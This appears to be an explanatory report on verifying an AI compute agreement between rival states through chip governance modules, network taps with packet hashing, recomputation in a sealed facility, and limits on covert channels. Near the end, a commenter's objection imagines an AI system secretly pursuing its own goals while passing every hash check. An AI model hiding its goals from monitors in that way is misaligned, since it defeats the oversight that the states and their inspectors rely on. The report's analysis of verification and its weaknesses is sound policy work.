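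Detection deters a state only if the state can't easily explain the evidence away. A hash mismatch could result from cheating, a faulty memory cell or a mistake in the checking software. Petrie and Aarne expect companies evading domestic rules to look for firmware flaws that let them deny any intention to cheat. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in changes that let cars falsely pass emissions tests. A simple module has fewer ways to fail by accident, so blaming an accident is less believable. The states would still need to test the module beforehand to learn how often ordinary faults occur.

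An open design is a greater risk for a module that enforces rules than for one that only records activity, because a state may decide to leave the agreement openly. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might then assign thousands of experts to find flaws and exploit any they find across all its chips. If the module only records, the open departure already gives the inspector the warning it wanted. But a module meant to block forbidden work has to withstand an attacker who has the full blueprint and no longer fears detection.

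### AI makes flaws cheaper to find

AI agents have made it much cheaper to search hardware designs for flaws. At the rate MacDonald and colleagues paid to scan OpenTitan, scanning a 1,000-line module would cost about $6, so each state could repeat the scan many times with different models. This evidence comes from hardware code, which AI models can read much like software. The OpenTitan scan did not cover finished chips, electromagnetic measurements or enclosures, where attacks also require laboratory equipment.

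Better search tools help both sides, but they also change the balance between them. In the ten-flaw example, when each side finds 30 percent of the flaws, the attacker finds an average of 2.1 that the defender misses. This rises to 2.5 when both find 50 percent, then falls to 0.9 when both find 90 percent. Better tools can therefore increase the danger until defenders are finding most of the flaws. Defenders should reach that point sooner with a small module than with a large one, because the tools can cover all of it.

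The states get this benefit only if they scan the design before manufacture. A flaw that AI can't find this year may be easy to find in three years, when the modules are already in place. The defenders would then have to replace the modules, or reload them if they are FPGAs, while an attacker could use the flaw immediately. A state whose AI model is much better than its rival's would also have an advantage. With a at 0.9 and d at 0.5, the attacker would again have 4.5 of the ten flaws to itself.

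### Getting people to report flaws

The states could use several methods to find more flaws and make silence less useful.

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Grounds for a complaint if a state hid a flaw | Nobody can easily prove what a state knew |
| Bounties | A reason for outsiders to report flaws | A government can offer more for silence |
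| Staged release | Time to find flaws while few modules are in use | A patient state can wait for full deployment |
| Public red-teaming | Skilled attackers who publish their results | Participants may hold back their best attacks |

A duty to disclose flaws is easy to write into an agreement but hard to enforce. The states could at least make the exchange fair by each handing over a hash of its list before either reveals what is on it. If both states report everything they found, the overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. For example, if each state reports three flaws and two are the same, the estimate is 3 × 3 ÷ 2 = 4.5. They have reported four different flaws, so perhaps half a flaw remains. But if one state hides the flaw that only it found, the estimate falls to 2 × 3 ÷ 2 = 3, and the other state would wrongly conclude that the lists were complete.

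Outsiders have less reason to keep quiet about flaws, and a bounty pays them to report what they find. Petrie and Aarne cite a public hacking challenge for Raspberry Pi's RP2350 chip, which led to at least one low-budget laser attack. A bounty may be a weaker incentive for a very simple module, because there may be no flaws to find. If there is a 10 percent chance that a serious flaw exists, and a researcher has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it does, a $1 million bounty is worth only $50,000 to that researcher on average. The states would do better to pay researchers for searching as well as for finding flaws.

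A staged release, with a few hundred modules in use before the states commit to 100,000, limits the cost of replacement if someone finds a flaw early. The states would also need to agree on how long to keep a reported flaw secret while they repair it. The ROCA researchers gave Infineon eight months, and Roche allowed about four and a half. Producing new silicon would probably take longer than either. Deadlines still matter because manufacturers can waste the time. Anderson recalls one that spent its whole grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

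Public red-teaming means inviting skilled people to attack the system before anyone depends on it. Anderson observes that hostile testers are often much better at finding flaws than evaluators paid by the manufacturer. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to test AI monitoring equipment this way. Lucid builds the system, and a government-funded research institute attacks it. Lucid won't see the test plan in advance, and the two sides will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including the failures.

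The first version will monitor two servers with 16 AI chips in total. It combines an FPGA management module, a programmable network card and the chips' own security features, so it is far more complex than a counter or a hash circuit. Lucid says this version won't be good enough for a treaty. Two rivals would also need to change the red-teaming arrangement, because neither would accept a red team that the other controlled. Each could appoint its own team alongside independent ones, but a team working for a state might still withhold its best attack so the state could use it later.

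## Can rivals do without a chip they both trust?

Public red-teaming can't rule out a flaw that one state has found and kept secret. If both states rely on the same chip, one such flaw could defeat the whole system. Each state could instead rely on its own chips and compare results with the other, which would remove the need for a jointly trusted chip. But the states would have to guard the buildings, know where all the AI chips are and be able to repeat AI calculations exactly. Nobody has yet built a complete system of this kind.

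Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the case for this approach in June 2026. He objects to jointly trusted chips partly because they would take too long. He wants a system that states can install within weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already mass-produce. It should cost less than 10 percent as much as the AI hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He also argues that failing to find a trojan doesn't prove there is none, so each state should distrust any processor it didn't make, even after inspecting it.

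That rule may be stricter than necessary for a counter or a hash circuit, since inspectors can image the whole circuit and prove that its logic is correct. The rule is easier to justify for the machines that recompute AI workloads, which have billions of transistors.

### Following one answer out of the building

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question and the model writes a 120-token answer, with each token sent in its own packet. Cankaya and colleagues would put a gateway device between the outside connection and the data center's internal network, at a point where traffic is unencrypted. The answer then goes through five steps.

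1. The gateway overwrites the free header fields and releases the packets on a fixed schedule, so that neither can carry a hidden message.
2. An optical splitter copies the light signal. One copy continues to the customer, and the other goes to a hash device that the inspector supplied.
3. The hash device turns 150 packets into one hash. These are the 120 packets of this answer and the first 30 of the next one. It doesn't add the time, because the last digits could hide a message. The host and the inspector each record when they receive the hash.
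4. The hash travels along its own fibre, where another splitter gives the host a copy. The host hashes its own record of the 150 packets and checks that the result is the same.
5. A relay that the host controls converts the hash from light to an electrical signal and back to light, which removes any hidden variation in the original light. A splitter then shows the relayed signal to the inspector's device, which checks that the host didn't change it.

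The inspector now has a hash but can't read the answer. If each hash covered only one token, the inspector could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Hashing at least 100 packets together makes such guessing impractical.

The host has to keep the original data for as long as the agreement requires. For a data center with 100,000 AI chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would be at most about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives to store that much would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center.

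Months later, the inspector picks this hash at random. The inspector's request enters a sealed facility inside the data center through a one-way optical link, which has a laser only at the sending end. The host supplies the two customers' questions, the answers and the technical details of the original run. Computers in the facility run the model again, rebuild the 150 packets and hash them. If the new hash matches the old one, the host has given a correct account of those packets.

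### A coin flip that neither state controls

The gateway needs random numbers for some header fields. When a data center opens a connection, for example, it chooses a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and a dishonest host could use that choice to send almost 15 bits of hidden information. Always using the same number would prevent this, but some header fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. If one state supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them.

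Cankaya and colleagues therefore have both states produce the numbers together. As with the random seed for an FPGA's layout, each state's device commits to a secret number before either device reveals its own. The gateway then combines the two numbers one bit at a time, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the inspector picked 0110 and the host picked 1011, the result would be 1101, though the numbers used in practice would be much longer. If either number is random, the result is random, however the other state chose its number.

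The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so the packets don't have to wait. Both states can see from the outgoing traffic whether the gateway used the right number each time. The device that reveals its number second learns the result first, so the state that controls it could have it stop when the result is unfavorable. But the other state would notice, so a state that wants to avoid suspicion couldn't do this often.

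### A small controller and a fast machine

Recomputing an AI workload takes powerful hardware, which may be too complex for the inspector to trust even if the inspector owns it. China, for example, might need American chips to repeat a calculation at a practical speed. Cankaya suggests pairing a fast, untrusted machine with a small controller that the inspector trusts.

Suppose the host says that a model, given a question, produced a particular list of numbers. The controller sends the fast machine the model and the question, but not the list, and then compares the machine's result with the list. Withholding the list prevents a corrupt machine from copying it, so the machine has to do the calculation to match the list reliably.

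This protection fails if the host can hide the expected answer in the question, because the host supplies both. A trojan in the fast machine could look for a hidden pattern, extract the false answer and return it. The inspector could make this harder by repeating some of the calculations on a different kind of machine. Cankaya has written a slow first version of software that reproduces an AI chip's arithmetic on other hardware.

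The controller only has to compare bits, manage memory, read file headers and check signatures. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, an earlier system in which a small device checks a complex processor's work before any output leaves the computer. TrustGuard's prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, which he considers short enough for formal verification.

### Where simplicity still matters

A design without a jointly trusted chip still has parts that both states must inspect, but these parts contain no logic circuits. The simplest optical splitter, for example, is two glass fibres fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope. If they need to cut one open, they can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

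| Part | Who has to trust it | What protects the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters, one-way links and enclosures | Both states | Both can inspect them |
| Hash device | The inspector | The host sees and recomputes every hash |
| Relay for outgoing hashes | The host | The inspector's device sees what the relay sent |
| Controller in the sealed facility | The state that supplied it | The other state's controller has to reach the same verdict |
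| Fast recomputation machine | Neither | The controller hides the expected answer and compares the result |

The hash device and the controllers should also be as simple as possible. Each state has to protect its own device from the other's hackers, and a small circuit has fewer flaws for hackers to exploit. The methods for inspecting small circuits and proving them correct are therefore still useful, but each state can apply them to its own hardware without the other's agreement. Cankaya says the logic in a network tap can be simple enough to inspect physically.

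The two approaches can also be combined. Cankaya and colleagues note that an open design and a transparent supply chain would add protection, although their system doesn't depend on either. If both states had inspected the hash device, a cheater would have to get past both the inspection and the cross-checks.

### Several processors that vote

FlexHEG includes an option between one jointly trusted chip and two separate systems. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the module contain several processors from different makers, which would vote. This helps when the processors have different weaknesses, but much less when they have a weakness in common.

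Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of secretly controlling each of three processors, independently of the others. The table also includes a case with a 5 percent chance that all three share a flaw that lets the attacker control all of them.

| Rule for accepting a report | False report passes, no shared flaw possible | False report passes, 5% chance of a shared flaw | Attacker can block a true report, no shared flaw possible |
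|---|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Two of three agree | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| All three agree | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring all three processors to agree makes a false report a hundred times less likely to pass if they have no flaws in common. Shared flaws would leave the risk at about a third of what it is with one processor, and adding more processors could never bring the risk below 5 percent.

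Shared flaws are easy to create by accident. Three makers might use the same cryptographic library, as many of Infineon's chips did, or build three different circuits from the same mistaken specification. SAFER PATH, an earlier prototype that Cankaya describes, compared the work of 30 processor cores on one FPGA. The cores were identical, so a flaw in their design would have affected all of them.

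Using different designs means checking more of them. Proving and inspecting three separate hash circuits still takes little work, but doing the same for three processors capable of running flexHEG's software would take a lot. Voting therefore adds the least work when the modules are simplest.

The table also assumes that each processor is equally likely to be corrupt, which is unrealistic for two rivals. If the United States is the host, China should expect the American processor to approve any report, and the United States should expect the Chinese one to reject true reports when that suits China. If two votes are enough, the third maker decides, and both states have a reason to bribe or infiltrate it. If all three must agree, China is safe from false reports but can block true ones.

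Voting doesn't prevent leaks either, because any processor that sees the host's secrets could try to send them out on its own. Something also has to count the votes. Comparing three 256-bit hashes takes about 1,500 logic gates, few enough for both states to inspect completely, so counting votes may be one of the best uses for a jointly trusted chip.

Cankaya's facility also has at least three sets of machines, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Splitters send each set's output to the others, so each state can compare the outputs itself.

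### Guards, cables and hidden signals

With separate devices, rivals don't have to trust chips as much, but they have to watch the building more closely. If a host runs one extra cable around the gateway, the hashes will be correct but will miss the traffic on that cable. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters or leaves. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio and sound signals. The states would inspect other parts at random, including the splitters and any seals.

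Cankaya expects that filters on power lines, shielding and radio jamming could keep hidden signals below a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a host would need about 250 years to send out a one-terabyte model, which is probably slow enough for the inspector. But the inspector's own machines in the sealed facility handle the host's secrets, and at the same rate they could leak a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method in 80 seconds. The facility would need much stricter guarding than the rest of the data center, which is more practical because the facility might be only three server racks.

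The gateway also can't monitor what happens inside the data center. A host could train a forbidden model there and keep it on the machines until the host was ready to leave the agreement openly. Cankaya suggests two more checks. Inspectors could compare the work the host declared with the amount the chips could have done. They could also fill the machines' memory with random data, erasing whatever was there, and then request random samples of that data to confirm that the machines had stored all of it. This would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of machines and hours for their drives. A simple counter beside each AI chip would help with the first check by measuring running time inside the data center.

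### Knowing where the chips are

A commenter on Cankaya's post objected that none of this works if a government can build a data center the inspector doesn't know about. As few as 10,000 hidden chips could break the limit in the example agreement in about four months. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but considered it outside his proposal, and expected the solutions to be more political than technical.

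Governance modules built into AI chips at the factory have an advantage here, because they go wherever the chips go. A host would have to remove or defeat each module before using the chip in secret. But this advantage applies only to new chips. Both approaches depend on finding the millions already in use.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action to governments, makes the same assumption. In its Plan A, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that the plan relies on both countries knowing where all the chips are. Many of the plan's critics objected to this and compared the regulation to a global surveillance system. The plan's most optimistic estimate is that 0.1 percent of the world's computing power would stay unmonitored, or 10,000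 of every 10 million chips.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

Two computers can get slightly different answers from adding the same numbers in different orders, because they round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, adds the other 4, rounds down again and ends with 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. AI chips add billions of numbers, and the order can depend on how many customers' questions they process together.

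A host could hide messages in these small differences, so Cankaya wants recomputation to reproduce every bit. The host would record the chip model, the software versions, the exact model weights and how it divided the work among chips. During normal use, only the number of questions in each batch changes, which the host can record as a single number.

One commenter on Cankaya's post called this a much bigger demand than the proposal implied. A single unpredictable component would break the match, much of the software is closed, and any update could cause new differences. If monitoring made honest work slow and expensive, companies would have a reason to move it to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that common software for running AI models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. He had tested this himself and added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its V4 model's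 software fully repeatable. The commenter accepted this for models answering questions, but not for training.

Reproducing the exact packets is a separate problem, because a computer's operating system decides how to divide data into packets and may do it differently each time. The host would have to store all the packets or use special networking software that always divides the data the same way.

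Cryptography might eventually replace the sealed facility. A zero-knowledge proof lets the host prove that a model produced an answer without revealing the model or the question. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If all passed, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the answers were false. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much work per proof. The main obstacle is that these proofs use whole numbers, and nobody has yet built one that efficiently reproduces an AI chip's rounding.

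### Training is harder to check than answering questions

Checking a training run is harder than checking an answer to a customer, which has a clear beginning and end and which a few machines can repeat. A training run has thousands of steps, each of which starts from the model that the previous step produced. To check step 50,000, the facility would need the complete state of the model after step 49,999 and enough hardware to repeat one step of a run that may have used a whole data center. For a model with a trillion parameters, that state would take up several terabytes.

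The important traffic travels over the fast internal links and never passes through the gateway. Cankaya would either enclose the whole training cluster within one monitored boundary or sample those links at random.

Another commenter asked whether the proposal would forbid training across several data centers. Cankaya called this a difficult special case, but expected future data centers to be large enough that training would not need to be split between sites. If states insisted on splitting it, inspectors could sample the links between sites without telling the host in advance which link or when. He suggested starting with the checks on answers and relying on audits of finished models until the checks on training are ready.

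The design therefore suits some agreements better than others. It could support a rule that a data center may only run approved models, because any training there would be a violation. But the example agreement allows training up to 10^26 operations, so inspectors would have to measure permitted training, which a counter does more directly. Cankaya doubts that a counter's totals are enough, since they can't show whether a host used an approved model for a forbidden purpose.

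### When the devices disagree

A check in the sealed facility can fail in three ways, and only one of them clearly shows that the host is at fault.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| The host can't supply data that match the hash | The host has failed the check |
| Recomputation gives a different answer | The host's account was false or something went wrong technically, so the states investigate |
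| The two states' machines reach different verdicts | No verdict leaves the facility, and the states investigate |

Disagreements can also leak information. The inspector's machine can block a verdict by deliberately producing a wrong result, and its government would notice that no verdict arrived. Each fault sends one bit, so Cankaya wants the states to agree on a maximum number of faults. The host can also send information by pretending that hardware has failed in the middle of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 real failures a day in a data center with 200,000 AI chips. If the host chose when each one happened, it could send about a kilobit a day, which is tiny compared with the other hidden channels.

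False alarms are a bigger concern. After the facility recomputed an answer, AI reviewers would judge whether the host had used the model for a forbidden purpose, and they would sometimes be wrong. Commenters on Cankaya's post argued that a cheater could hide among these mistakes until the inspector learned to ignore the alarms. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 answers a day and the reviewers wrongly flag 0.1 percent of them, which is ten a day. A host that cheats in 0.01 percent of answers adds only one alarm a day, which nobody would notice. Over 100 days, there would be about 1,100 alarms instead of 1,000, an excess of about three standard deviations. That would give the inspector good reason for suspicion if it knew the normal rate precisely, but it still couldn't tell which alarms were real.

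Some rules avoid this problem. Checking whether a model is on an approved list is an exact comparison that requires no judgment, so states that want fewer disputes could begin with rules like that. For rules that depend on judgment, Cankaya says the states need to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed, but he doesn't specify the procedure.

Another objection in the comments was that the proposal considers only dishonest governments. An AI system that secretly pursued its own goals could produce traffic that passed every hash check, because the host would be running the declared model. The threat of punishment might not deter such a system. The sealed facility could check the answers for signs of hidden goals, but the cross-checks between states aren't designed to find them.

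### Which approach could be ready sooner?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips. Network taps avoid most of this delay because technicians can attach them to existing data centers. Cankaya sets deployment within "weeks or months" as a design requirement, but this is not a forecast based on a working system.

The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, roughly 1/2,500 the speed of a 100 Gb/s link. Cankaya and colleagues expect faster hardware to close this gap, since other teams have built devices that clean network traffic at 100 Gb/s. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, using one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one server for recomputation.

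Engineers have started to test parts of the approach. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that checks whether a model probably produced an answer while allowing for small rounding differences. This is easier than exact recomputation but leaves a host some room to hide messages. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power measurements and ways to wipe memory.

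Unlike Cankaya's design, Lucid Computing's testbed relies partly on security features inside the AI chips. Lucid plans to run the project for 18 months on servers that are doing real work. Its targets include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent, and detecting when someone moves a chip without permission or when network traffic exceeds an approved level. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation systems for its government-funded red team to attack.

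Plan A combines network taps and recomputation with regular memory wipes and limits on the connections between racks, so it could be used before any one method is perfect. A slow connection is a useful backup because it restricts training even if the host finds a way to defeat the taps.

According to Lucid Computing, a status report by Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms but rated four other areas "not on track": the security of recomputation servers, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly in place, and physical security. Red-teaming of recomputation had not started. Lucid adds that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 AI chips, and it expects the hardest parts to be the number of devices and proving that technicians installed each one correctly.
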